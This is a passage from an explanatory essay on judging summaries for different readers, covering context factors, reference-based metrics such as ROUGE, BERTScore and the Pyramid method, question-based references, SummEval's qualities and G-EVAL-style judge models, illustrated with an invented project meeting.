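# How to judge a summary when the right one depends on who reads it and why

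## Why one meeting has several good summaries

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer text or a conversation, keeping only what matters. Abstracts, minutes, book synopses and the recaps that meeting software sends after a video call are all summaries. The text or transcript that a summary condenses is its source. Researchers have worked on producing summaries by computer since the late 1950s, and language models now write many of them. Anyone who wants to judge a summary has to decide what counts as important in its source.

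Karen Spärck Jones's *Automatic summarising* (1998) defines a summary as a reduction of the source to "what is important in the source", by selection, generalisation or both. Selection keeps some statements and drops others. Generalisation replaces details with something broader, as when a writer turns two dates into "a two-week delay". She presented this definition as a starting point, and later in the paper extended it so that the summary's purpose helps to determine what the writer condenses and how. Under Inderjeet Mani's definition, which *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) quotes with approval, the important content should reach the user "in a manner sensitive to the user's or application's needs". Many writers on the subject still assume a single list of important things. *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues,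 2022), for example, describes the goal for meetings as a version that "homes in on the most important points of the discussion".

### One meeting, three readers

Suppose that a project team meets for an hour. Six things come out of the meeting:

1. The launch moves from 3 to 17 March.
2. Priya, an engineer who was absent, must fix the login bug by Friday.
3. The project has overspent its budget by £40,000.
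4. The team chose Supplier B because it is 15% cheaper.
5. Tom doubted the test results and got no answer.
6. The team discussed recording customer calls but decided nothing.

Three people will read about this meeting without having been there. Priya wants to know what she has to do and by when. The finance director wants to know about money, and about anything likely to cost more of it. An auditor who opens the file a year later wants to know why the team decided as it did, and whether anyone objected. Here are two summaries they might receive:

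> **Summary X:** "Launch moves to 17 March. Priya fixes the login bug by Friday."
>
> **Summary Y:** "The project is £40,000 over budget. Supplier B was chosen because it is 15% cheaper. Launch slips two weeks."

The transcript supports every statement in both summaries, a property that researchers call faithfulness. The "two weeks" in Y is the gap between the two launch dates. But Priya wouldn't learn from Y that she has a bug to fix, and she could work out the new launch date only if she remembered the old one. The finance director wouldn't learn about the £40,000 from X. For the auditor, Y explains the choice of supplier, but neither summary mentions Tom's doubt about the tests, which could be the one thing the auditor is looking for if the product later failed. The "Friday" in X is clear to Priya this week, but a year later the auditor couldn't tell which Friday it was.

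A summary of the invented meeting could include all six facts in about sixty words, but a real meeting has too many facts to include them all. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts separate facts from a meeting transcript and scores each for relevance before writing a summary. On average, the system kept 40% of the facts, and a summary of 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) had about nine main facts and twelve supporting ones. A person or program therefore has to choose what to include. Kirstein and colleagues say that a basic difficulty of meetings is that importance varies from reader to reader, and that most systems still give everyone the same summary.

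The choice of what to include can also be made in different places. Spärck Jones described two families of program that dominated the field in the 1990s. Text extraction uses the source itself to judge importance, copying out sentences that stand out by their position, vocabulary or cue phrases. In fact extraction, a person decides beforehand what kind of content to look for, and the program fills in the blanks. If the team had spent half its hour on whether to record customer calls, a text-extraction program might well put that discussion first, even though it led to nothing and perhaps none of the three readers cares much about it. A fact-extraction program set to look for sums of money would always pick out the overspend but would never mention Tom.

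### What a summary depends on

Spärck Jones gave the name *context factors* to the conditions that shape a summary, and sorted them into input, purpose and output.

Input factors describe the source: its structure, length, language and literary form, the knowledge it assumes, and whether there is one source or several. Her example is a company's progress report, arranged by task and full of in-house names. Whoever summarises it must decide whether to keep the order of the tasks or regroup them as finished and unfinished, and whether to spell out the departments' acronyms. Both choices depend on the summary's purpose. "Supplier B" and "the login bug" are also in-house names, which Priya's colleagues understand but the auditor may not.

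Purpose factors, which she considered the most important, cover situation, audience and use. A situation is *tied* when the writer knows in advance who will use the summary, for what and when, as with product descriptions that a marketing department needs for one particular sales drive. It is *floating* when nobody can specify this, as with a journal of technical abstracts. Audiences run from the targeted, such as the lawyers who read a professional abstract journal, to the untargeted, such as the readers of a mass-market magazine. For use, Spärck Jones listed five possibilities:

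- retrieving a source, that is, finding it among others;
- previewing a source before reading it;
- substituting for a source that the reader will not open;
- refreshing the memory of a source already read;
- prompting the reader to act, by which she meant going to read the source.

The synopsis of a lecture course, for instance, is a preview, so it may give more space to the aims of the course than the lectures do. Priya's case fits the last item on the list only loosely, because X prompts her to repair software and she may never open the transcript. Spärck Jones called her account of purposes only a beginning, so the loose fit doesn't count against it.

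Output factors are the properties of the summary itself. Its *material* may cover everything important in the source or only a chosen part, such as the observations in an astronomy paper. Its *format* may be running prose or text under fixed headings. Its *style* may be informative ("the project is £40,000 over budget") or indicative ("the team discussed the budget"). It may also review the source critically or set several sources side by side.

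The three groups work together as a kind of function: given this input, meet this purpose by means of that output. Spärck Jones worked through a case in which a library service sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The input is a single review in literary prose, of any length. The situation is floating, because the service does not know who will read the mailing or what else they will consult; the audience is broad; and the summary substitutes for a review that the librarian may not be able to get. From this she derived a short piece of running text which covers the whole review and indicates what the reviewer discussed and thought of the book. The same procedure gives three different results for the project meeting:

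| Reader | Situation | Use | Summary that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Tied: one engineer, this week | Prompt to act | Partial: her task, its deadline, the new launch date |
| Finance director | Tied: one manager, the current budget | Substitute for the transcript | Partial: the overspend, the supplier and its price, the delay |
| Auditor | Floating: nobody yet knows what the auditor will ask | Retrieval, or a substitute | Covering: decisions with reasons, objections, open questions, full dates |

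Nothing in this reasoning suggests that one text could do all three jobs. Spärck Jones called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp, and concluded that nobody can evaluate a summary properly without knowing what it is for. She pointed out that even an abstract that just mirrors its source assumes its readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers do. Few system builders took this up. Nine years later, her review *Automatic summarising* (2007) found that systems were often poorly grounded in the context factors. In 2020, ter Hoeve and colleagues still found little work on what summaries are for, with some exceptions, such as summaries that answer a reader's question. *QMSum* (2021) provided a collection of meetings with summaries of this kind, with the stated aim of catering to different people's needs.

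### Real readers and real records

Real meetings also produce pairs of records like X and Y. Gibson (2022), in *Minutes of History*, compared secret White House tapes of four National Security Council meetings with attendees' notes. Two sets of notes survive for the meeting on the morning of 23 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, one by CIA director John McCone and one by national security adviser McGeorge Bundy. Both men recorded the same five decisions, including decisions to start enforcing the naval blockade of Cuba the next morning and to order more surveillance flights.

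Bundy's and McCone's summaries often differed on points other than the decisions. McCone went into more detail about whom to contact in Congress and the press. Gibson suggests this was presumably because he was the one who had to contact them. Bundy noted that the president wanted a report on the effects of a blockade on Cuba, which McCone left out. Only McCone included the assurance that there was a plan for rescuing pilots downed at sea.

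Gibson's explanation that each man wrote down what bore on his own job fits the entries well, but it is an inference from one meeting. McCone's entry about an agreement to station a CIA representative with the military planners needs a different explanation, because the tape has no trace of that agreement. Two records of a meeting can therefore differ because their writers had different needs or because one includes something the source does not support. The shared decisions also took some interpreting, because President Kennedy firmly approved only one of the five. For the other four, the secretary of defense made a proposal, nobody objected, and Kennedy said "okay" or spoke as if the matter were settled.

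Office workers report similar differences. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of automatic recap: a short list of highlights and tasks, and longer minutes divided into chapters. They showed seven Microsoft employees both versions for one of their own meetings. The employees preferred the highlights for a quick overview and for sharing decisions, and the chapters for understanding how a discussion had gone. Six of the seven found some highlights irrelevant to them. In a status meeting, for example, people report in turn, and one person's report may not interest the next. One participant was wary of deleting entries: "I might delete something that is important to others."

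We can't tell how common such differences are from seven people at one company, nearly all describing research meetings. But these people had an advantage over hired judges because they knew the meetings and had work to do after them.

Even a single reader may want several things from one summary. Ter Hoeve and colleagues surveyed 82 students at Dutch universities about summaries that someone else had made for them. Those who could recall one they had used ticked an average of 2.57 uses for it. Readers of a written source also differ in what they need, as they do with a meeting. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may need its methods and statistics, while a family doctor may be better served by what it implies for patients and who should not have the vaccine.

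### The terms, and what is in dispute

A *reference summary* is a summary, usually written by a person, used as the standard for judging others. It is already written with a particular reader in mind. For example, *Annotation*, the guide to the AMI Corpus of recorded meetings, specifies about 200 words under headings for a general abstract, decisions, problems and actions, in terms that people who missed the meeting can understand. Such a summary would suit the auditor fairly well but would give Priya a good deal that she does not need.

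A *metric* is a procedure for scoring a summary, for instance by counting the words it shares with a reference summary. A *rubric* is a set of stated requirements, called criteria, with rules for scoring them and combining the scores. A *judge model* is a language model that scores or compares summaries. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes one set of judge-model instructions that reserves the top mark of 5 for a summary that "perfectly captures all important content, no redundancy", without specifying the reader for whom the content should be important. Kirstein and colleagues, by contrast, give their judge model a *reader profile*, a short description of the reader's role, knowledge and goals. *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, judges' verdicts match. It is usually used to check the judges, but Cachola and colleagues declined to use it that way because people with different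 backgrounds should be expected to disagree about the same summary. For example, Priya would be right to choose X, and the finance director would be right to choose Y.

There are five main views on how to judge summaries when readers differ like this. We can compare a summary with others that people have written; score it on qualities that don't depend on the reader, such as fluency; apply criteria written for a particular reader; test what readers can do with its help; or show judges two summaries and ask which is better. People who hold these views disagree on four questions. Can anyone write down in advance what makes a summary good, or do people recognise quality only when they compare summaries? When judges disagree, is one of them wrong, or do they need different things? Is any part of quality the same for every reader? Can a language model judge on the reader's behalf?

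## Comparing a summary with summaries written by people

Most researchers who build summarisation systems test them against reference summaries. For each source in a collection, a program measures how closely the system's output resembles the references, and the average is the system's score. In *References Matter*, Casola and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of the summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004. BERTScore, the next most common reference-based metric, appeared in 44%.

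The method is popular because, once the reference summaries exist, a program can score a new system at almost no cost, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. Human judges are slower and less consistent. For *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues paid workers for 10,000 gradings of the output of 25 systems on 100 news articles. They then dropped more than a fifth of the gradings, all from the workers who disagreed most often with the majority.

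Reference summaries also show what people chose to include from a source, which is arguably better evidence of what they find important than ratings they give when asked. For this reason, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, based their method on how people write summaries. They cite an earlier experiment in which judges estimated how much of a reference's content a summary covered, and agreed with their own previous estimates only 82% of the time.

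Overlap scores can also agree well with human opinion. At the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, a yearly comparison of systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, systems wrote 250-word answers to questions about sets of news articles. Two judges rated how well each answer responded to its question. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) reports that ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, had a correlation of 0.92 with one judge's ratings of 25 systems and 0.88 with the other's. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of only 0.83 with each other, so for ranking systems by their average over 20 topics, ROUGE-2 predicted each judge better than the other judge did. But the systems, the judges and the people who wrote the references all worked from the same question, which removes much of the difficulty that Priya, the finance director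 and the auditor present.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

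$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Both formulas measure recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers. Dividing instead by the length of the summary gives precision. Papers often report F1, which combines recall *R* and precision *P* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a colleague's reference summary of the project meeting is "launch delayed two weeks, budget overspent", and a system produces "Launch delayed two weeks, budget underspent". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 5/6, or 0.83. ROUGE-2 is 4/5, because only the pair "budget overspent" is missing. But the system's summary is wrong about the budget, which the finance director cares about most.

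"Release slips a fortnight and costs exceed plan" scores 0 on all three measures, although it means the same as the reference. "Priya fixes login bug by Friday" is true and is what Priya needs, but it also scores 0 because the colleague wrote the reference for somebody else.

The order of true statements also affects the score. "Budget overspent, launch delayed two weeks" contains all six words of the reference, but their longest common subsequence is the four words "launch delayed two weeks", so its ROUGE-L score is 4/6, lower than the false summary's.

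A six-word reference is a harsh test, because a real paraphrase of a longer one would rarely avoid every word in it. But a longer reference doesn't help with the false summary, since one wrong word in 100 would lower ROUGE-1 by only a hundredth.

### Matching words by meaning

Measuring how similar words are, instead of counting exact matches, can help a metric recognise paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach and gives an example where older metrics fail. When the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU, the usual overlap metric for machine translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". So does METEOR, even though it also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.

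BERTScore starts by running both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is at most 1. The metric then pairs each word of the reference *x* with the most similar word of the summary *y*, and the other way round:

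$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i\in x}\max_{y_j\in y}\cos(x_i,y_j)\qquad P=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j\in y}\max_{x_i\in x}\cos(x_i,y_j)\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An optional setting gives rare words more weight than common ones.

In practice the raw scores bunch together. When Casola and colleagues scored summaries by four language models on one news collection, the four averages fell between 89.67 and 90.10 out of 100. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues had proposed rescaling the scores for this reason. They scored a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences, took the average as a baseline *b*, and replaced each score *R* with (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing the order of the systems.

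BERTScore should give "release slips a fortnight" substantial credit, because "launch" and "release" appear in similar contexts. But so do "overspent" and "underspent", so the false summary would probably keep a high score. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found BERTScore more robust than other metrics on sentence pairs designed to produce misleading scores, but their main tests used translations and image captions. A translator has to convey everything in the original, whereas a summary writer has to decide what to leave out. The formula also takes no account of who will read the summary.

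### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau took it as their starting point that no single best reference summary exists. Their Pyramid method uses several references and relies on people to compare the meanings:

1. Several people summarise the same source independently.
2. Annotators look for passages in these reference summaries that express the same information, whatever the wording. Each piece of information is a content unit, no longer than a clause.
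3. Each unit gets a weight equal to the number of writers who included it.
4. Annotators find the units in the summary under test, add up their weights, and divide by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. A unit that no reference writer included has a weight of zero.

In an example from Nenkova and colleagues, six people summarised news reports about a manager named Lopez who left General Motors for Volkswagen. One wrote of his "hiring", another of his "recruitment", and a third that he "left his job". All six included the move, so it got a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, so it got a weight of 3. The method is called the pyramid method because the results usually have a few pieces of information at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one writer did.

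In the project meeting example, suppose four colleagues each write a summary containing three facts. All four include the new launch date, three include the overspend and three include the choice of Supplier B. One includes Priya's bug and one includes Tom's doubt. Nobody includes the discussion about recording calls. If each fact counts as one unit, the weights are 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1. The best possible total is 4 for a summary with one unit, 7 for two and 10 for three.

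| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 against the six-word reference | Pyramid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch delayed two weeks, budget underspent | No | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Release slips a fortnight and costs exceed plan | Yes | 0 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Priya fixes login bug by Friday | Yes | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The paraphrase now gets full marks. The false summary loses credit for the budget, but a false statement scores the same as a true one that no reference writer chose, since both have a weight of zero. The summary for Priya still comes last.

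This happens because a fact's weight is the number of writers who included it, so a fact that everyone finds moderately useful outweighs one that is essential to a single reader. Of the two summaries that opened the discussion of this meeting, X (the launch and Priya's bug) scores 5/7, or 0.71, while Y (the overspend, the supplier and the launch) scores 10/10. If the four writers had been engineers on Priya's team, all of them might have included the launch and the bug, two the supplier, one the overspend and one Tom's doubt. X would then score 8/8 and Y 7/10, reversing the ranking even though the meeting and the two summaries were the same.

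Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that the weights assume equally capable writers. The weights also assume that the writers had the same kind of reader in mind. Nenkova and Passonneau doubted that any correct account of a source's content existed, because people who write summaries have different knowledge and goals. They described a pyramid as an emerging consensus about the content that people most often pick out. That consensus is a reasonable standard for a general summary that goes to everyone, but it is much less suitable for an auditor looking for the one objection that most people at the meeting have forgotten.

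A later version of the score penalizes short summaries aimed at one person even more. It divides by the best total for a summary as long as the average reference, which is three units in the example, so Priya's summary falls from 1/4 to 1/10. At the 2005 conference, this modified score was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes than the original and agreed better with the two judges, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.90. However, ROUGE-2, which takes much less work, agreed even better with one of the judges.

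Many newer collections, including the one Bhandari and colleagues used, have only one reference for each source, so every unit has the same weight. One of their reference summaries, about a football match, yields 13 units, of which a system's summary contained seven. Bayern Munich's win over Porto counts for as much as the fact that a player led the celebrations with a megaphone. Bhandari and colleagues found that, by this standard, ROUGE-2 was the best of eight metrics at ranking their 25 systems. This supports ROUGE only to a limited extent, because the human graders checked summaries against the same reference that ROUGE used. A reference that left out what a reader needed would have distorted both sets of scores in the same way.

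Dividing a reference into units consistently is also hard. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tried to make it more systematic by turning each reference into short questions and answers about its verbs. Suppose the reference credits a British firm with developing a vaccine, and a summary mentions that the vaccine took 30 years to develop but not who developed it. The older scheme gives the summary no credit for this, while the new one gives it credit for the development but not for the firm. The 500 reference summaries have 8,652 question–answer pairs, about 17 each, most of them written by crowd workers.

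Zhang, Wan and colleagues then compared ten systems on 50 news articles. GPT-4 had the lowest ROUGE-2 score, an F1 of 0.13, but its summaries contained 55% of the units, against 56% for the best systems. So its low word-overlap score was mostly due to its wording. Because the basic unit score measures recall, a summary that copied the whole article would get full marks, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues had to add penalties for length and repetition.

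### How much depends on who wrote the reference

If human summaries are a sound standard, they should score well against one another. Casola and colleagues tested this on three collections with several human summaries of each source. SummEval has 11 summaries for each of 100 news articles, GUMSum has five for each of 48 documents in 12 genres, and DUC2004 has four very short ones for most of its 489 news articles. They scored every human summary against the others of the same source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average ROUGE-L was 28.5 for SummEval, 27.5 for GUMSum and 24.9 for DUC2004.

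The scores also varied widely within a single source. For a typical SummEval article, the best and worst human summaries were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1, while the best and worst system summaries were less than 20 points apart. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the sets of references behind them differ, but they suggest that the choice of reference could matter more than the differences between systems.

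Casola and colleagues tested this by picking one reference at random for each source, ranking the systems, and repeating the procedure 100 times. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table gives the average tau for six metrics, including BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings of text.

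| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means that two random choices of reference put about a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders. A researcher who uses ROUGE-1 with a single reference, as many do, could easily name the wrong system as best. On SummEval, the metrics that go beyond exact word matches were clearly steadier, but on the other two collections BERTScore was the least steady of the six. Those columns are rough, because with only four systems one swap changes tau by a third. Casola and colleagues think the high figures for DUC2004 may come from its format, which limited summaries to 75 characters.

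A metric can give steady results and still disagree with people's ratings. Casola and colleagues also hired three master's students to rate the GUMSum summaries without telling them which were written by people and which by language models. On individual summaries, the metrics had little or no correlation with the students' ratings, and adding references did not help. Twenty years earlier, Nenkova and Passonneau had found something similar when they ranked five human summaries of the same articles. Counting shared words gave rankings that agreed poorly with those from a pyramid built from nine references. The average correlation was 0.12 when the count used one reference and 0.35 when it used four. The high correlations at the 2005 conference came from averages over 20 topics, where errors on individual summaries can cancel out. Such averages may be good enough for someone choosing a system,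 but they are less useful to a reader who has only one summary.

The students often preferred the machine-written summaries. They chose a summary by Claude 3.5 as the best for its document 17% of the time, against 9% for a typical human summary. On average, they also rated Claude 3.5's summaries slightly higher for relevance and clearly higher for coherence. If a summary is scored by its similarity to a human one, a system that already writes better than the human can raise its score by writing worse. This problem has presumably grown, since Claude 3.5 is now an old model.

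### Which errors the scores detect in meeting summaries

Meetings, unlike news articles, usually don't state their main points near the start. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the usual metrics work on meetings. The systems it covers are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest commercial model among them was GPT-3.5, but researchers still use most of the metrics.

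Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues had five models summarise the same 35 meetings. Four graduate students marked eight kinds of error in the 175 summaries, including missing information, repetition, events in the wrong order, and hallucination (content that the meeting does not support). The main analysis used the 35 summaries by one model, LED, and measured how each metric's score varied with each kind of error. A useful score should fall when an error is present, so the correlation between score and error should be negative.

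ROUGE-1 fell when information was missing (a correlation of −0.40), and all three versions of ROUGE fell when events were out of order (between −0.35 and −0.46). None of the ten metrics fell clearly when a summary contained invented material. The correlation was 0.05 for ROUGE-1 and 0.10 for BERTScore. In about a third of the combinations of metric and error, the score either did not change or rose. LENS, a metric from research on simplifying texts, rose when events were out of order (0.45).

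The students also rated how serious each error was. Scores from BLEU and from QuestEval, a metric that generates questions and compares the answers, tended to rise as the hallucinations got worse (correlations of 0.35 and 0.34). For missing information, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and severity was 0.07, so ROUGE-1 gave some sign that a summary had left something out but almost none of how much the omission mattered.

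These figures need some caution because, with ten metrics, eight errors and only 35 summaries, about four of the 80 correlations would look statistically significant by chance. Eight did in the analysis of severity, and the two for hallucination only just passed the threshold, so they could be due to chance. The finding that no metric reliably fell with hallucination is easier to believe because it fits the way the metrics work. For example, the hallucination "budget underspent" changes only one word in six.

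The missing-information result has a different weakness. The students had to say whether a summary left out "crucial information", and Priya and the finance director would disagree about whether summary X did.

### Collecting more references

Defenders of reference summaries can reply that one reference is not enough. Nenkova and Passonneau tested how many are needed. They gathered ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles, treated a pyramid built from nine of them as the truth, and counted how often a smaller pyramid led to a different conclusion about a pair of summaries. The conclusion was wrong 35% of the time with one reference and 10% of the time with five. Most of the remaining errors were failures to detect a difference. With four or more references, the worse summary was essentially never judged better.

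Rankings based on only a few reference summaries can be misleading. Nenkova and Passonneau scored four human summaries of reports about Philippine Airlines, using three references for each, and got 0.76, 0.67, 0.59 and 0.43. With nine references, the same summaries scored 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, which reversed their order. The summary that had ranked first left out four facts, including the failure of talks with another airline, that few of the original writers had mentioned but many of the later ones did.

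Teufel and van Halteren concluded that stable results need 20 to 30 references, more than the Pyramid studies estimated. Nenkova and colleagues explain that the two groups were estimating different things. Teufel and van Halteren wanted almost the same ranking every time, while the Pyramid studies ignored score differences below 0.06. Casola and colleagues found that on SummEval, the version of ROUGE that uses only the best-matching reference needs five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore is with one.

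Using more references makes the result depend less on who happened to write them. It also helps with paraphrase, because at least one writer is more likely to have used the same word as the summary being judged, such as "fortnight". But it takes considerable work. Each source needs several writers, and a pyramid also needs annotators to match up what they wrote. Nenkova and Passonneau called building a pyramid laborious. They found 34 to 40 content units in four summaries and about 60 in ten. In van Halteren and Teufel's collection of 50 summaries of a single text, new content was still appearing in the last summaries added.

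It is less clear that more references help Priya. Suppose the pool for the project meeting contains two summaries, "launch delayed two weeks, budget overspent" and "Priya fixes login bug by Friday", and a system produces the second. If ROUGE-1 averages the comparisons with the two references, the summary scores 0.5, and a mixture of both references may score as well or better while serving neither reader fully. If ROUGE-1 takes the best match, the summary scores 1, even when the system sends it to the finance director. A high score then shows only that the summary resembles one written for some reader, who may not be the reader who receives it. To correct this, the evaluator would have to label each reference with its intended reader and compare each summary only with the references for that reader. This would shrink the pool again, perhaps to a single summary.

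### Writing a reference for each question

*QMSum*, the collection that the 35 meetings above came from, uses a version of this labelling. For each of 232 meetings, students wrote one or two general questions, such as a request to summarise the whole meeting, and several specific ones, such as why one person disagreed with another. They then wrote a summary to answer each question, producing 1,808 pairs of questions and summaries, or 7.8 per meeting.

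This does correct Priya's score of 0. If the question is what Priya has to do, the reference becomes "Priya fixes login bug by Friday", and the summary that scored 0 against the colleague's reference now scores 1. The summary about the launch and the budget scores 0, as it should.

The problems of wording and truth recur, however, because each question has only one reference and the summaries are again scored with ROUGE. The *QMSum* project had graduate students inspect 100 summaries by the models of the time. The students found that 74% contained factual errors and 31% were unrelated to the question. The ROUGE scores could not show either problem. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but ROUGE is no better at detecting the ones that remain.

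The price is moderate for one reference summary per question but high for several. An annotator needed one to two hours per meeting and was paid about $14, or $28 for a long committee meeting. If every question needed five references, as the Pyramid studies suggest, each meeting would require about 39 summaries.

The questions may also differ from those real readers would ask. The students wrote them from a prepared list of question types rather than collecting them from people who had missed a meeting. The organisers had to ask the students to vary their choices because they kept returning to the same types. In a sample of 100 questions, 40 concerned exchanges between several people, 22 somebody's opinion, 19 a conclusion or decision, 12 the meeting as a whole and only 7 the reasons for something. The auditor wants reasons, and annotators rated questions about reasons the hardest to find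 material for in the transcript.

A question also conveys less than a full description of the reader. The finance director and the auditor might both ask why the team chose Supplier B. The finance director would be satisfied with the 15% saving, while the auditor might want to know whether anyone had considered the alternatives. And nobody can write a reference summary for a question the auditor hasn't thought of yet.

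Reference summaries for each question are therefore most useful for testing a system on past meetings whose readers had predictable needs. They can't be used to check a new meeting's summary before it goes out, because someone would first have to write the summary Priya is waiting for.

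## Scoring the same qualities for every summary

A judge who has the transcript of a meeting doesn't need a reference summary. The judge reads each summary beside the transcript and scores it on the same list of qualities. Researchers call this reference-free evaluation. It works even on a summary of a meeting that ended five minutes ago, before anyone sends it out.

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) gives the main reasons for scoring summaries without references. Nobody has to pay for references, and the score doesn't depend on how many there are or how good they are. A score that needs only the source and the summary can also be used for more than comparing systems. For example, a program can write several summaries and send out the one that scores highest.

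### SummEval's four qualities

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, asked people to rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and many later studies have used the same list:

- *Coherence*: the sentences build into a well-organised whole and are not just "a heap of related information".
- *Consistency*: the source supports every statement. This is faithfulness under another name.
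- *Fluency*: each sentence is grammatical and easy to read.
- *Relevance*: the summary selects the important content of the source, without repetition or excess.

Five crowd workers and three experts who had written about summarisation rated the output of 16 systems on 100 news articles, which makes 12,800 sets of ratings. A researcher can compare any two systems on each quality because all the marks are on one scale. The raters also marked the reference summaries that came with the articles, which a reference-based metric can't do because a reference compared with itself always gets full marks. The references did badly. The experts gave them an average of 3.77 for relevance, while a program that copies the first three sentences of each article got 4.14. Some of the references contained links and teasers for other articles.

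The experts' agreement was initially 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. It rose to 0.71 after they saw one another's scores and reconsidered the marks that differed most. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence. The crowd workers' average marks had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped, contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently not distinguishing false statements from bad writing.

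*Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports similar trouble. Its annotators' agreement on the four qualities was close to 0, and the study kept only coherence and consistency. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares the instructions three other papers gave judge models for scoring fluency on SummEval. One had no definition of fluency, one had a new definition, and the third used the original but described the lowest mark as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. So marks are comparable within one study, but two papers that both report "fluency" may have measured different things.

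### Relevant to whom?

A rater who knew nothing about the three readers of the project meeting could still mark summaries X and Y for coherence, consistency and fluency. (Some people dispute whether even faithfulness is the same for every reader, but nothing in this example turns on it.) Both summaries are grammatical, the transcript supports both, and both are a little abrupt. Relevance is different. Plausible marks would be:

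| Quality | X (launch date, Priya's bug) | Y (overspend, supplier, delay) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Consistency | 5 | 5 |
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance to Priya | 5 | 2 |
| Relevance to the finance director | 2 | 5 |
| Relevance to the auditor | 1 | 3 |

SummEval's definition requires "only important information from the source document" but doesn't specify a reader, so each rater has to imagine one. This may do little harm with a newspaper article, because most raters can picture an ordinary newspaper reader. But with a meeting, one rater might picture an engineer who missed it and another a manager, and they would rank X and Y in opposite orders while following the same instructions.

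Averaging the four scores makes the problem harder to see. For the finance director, X averages 4.0 out of 5, although it omits the £40,000. Three of the four scores are for being well written and true, which almost any summary by a current model will be.

### How a judge model arrives at a score

Eight people can't rate every summary that a company produces, so researchers have passed the rating form to language models. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, set out an influential way of doing so:

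1. A prompt tells the model that it will see a summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality. The prompt then defines the quality. For coherence, the definition is SummEval's own.
2. The model writes a short list of evaluation steps from this prompt, and the researcher adds the list to the prompt.
3. The model receives the article and the summary along with the prompt, and fills in a form with a mark from 1 to 5.
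4. A program replaces this single mark with the mean of all the possible marks, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.

If the possible marks are $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and the model gives mark $s_i$ with probability $p(s_i)$, the score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i)\,s_i$$

GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues ran it 20 times on each summary and used the proportion of runs that gave each mark. Suppose 20 runs on the relevance of summary X give a 2 twice, a 3 twelve times and a 4 six times. The score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. If Y gets a 3 eleven times and a 4 nine times, its score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.45. Without the weighting they would tie, because the most frequent mark for both is 3. Such ties were common, because models tend to give whole numbers and to favour one of them. *Semantic Containment as a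 Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same weighting to marks out of 100 for how harmless and how clear a language model's answers are.

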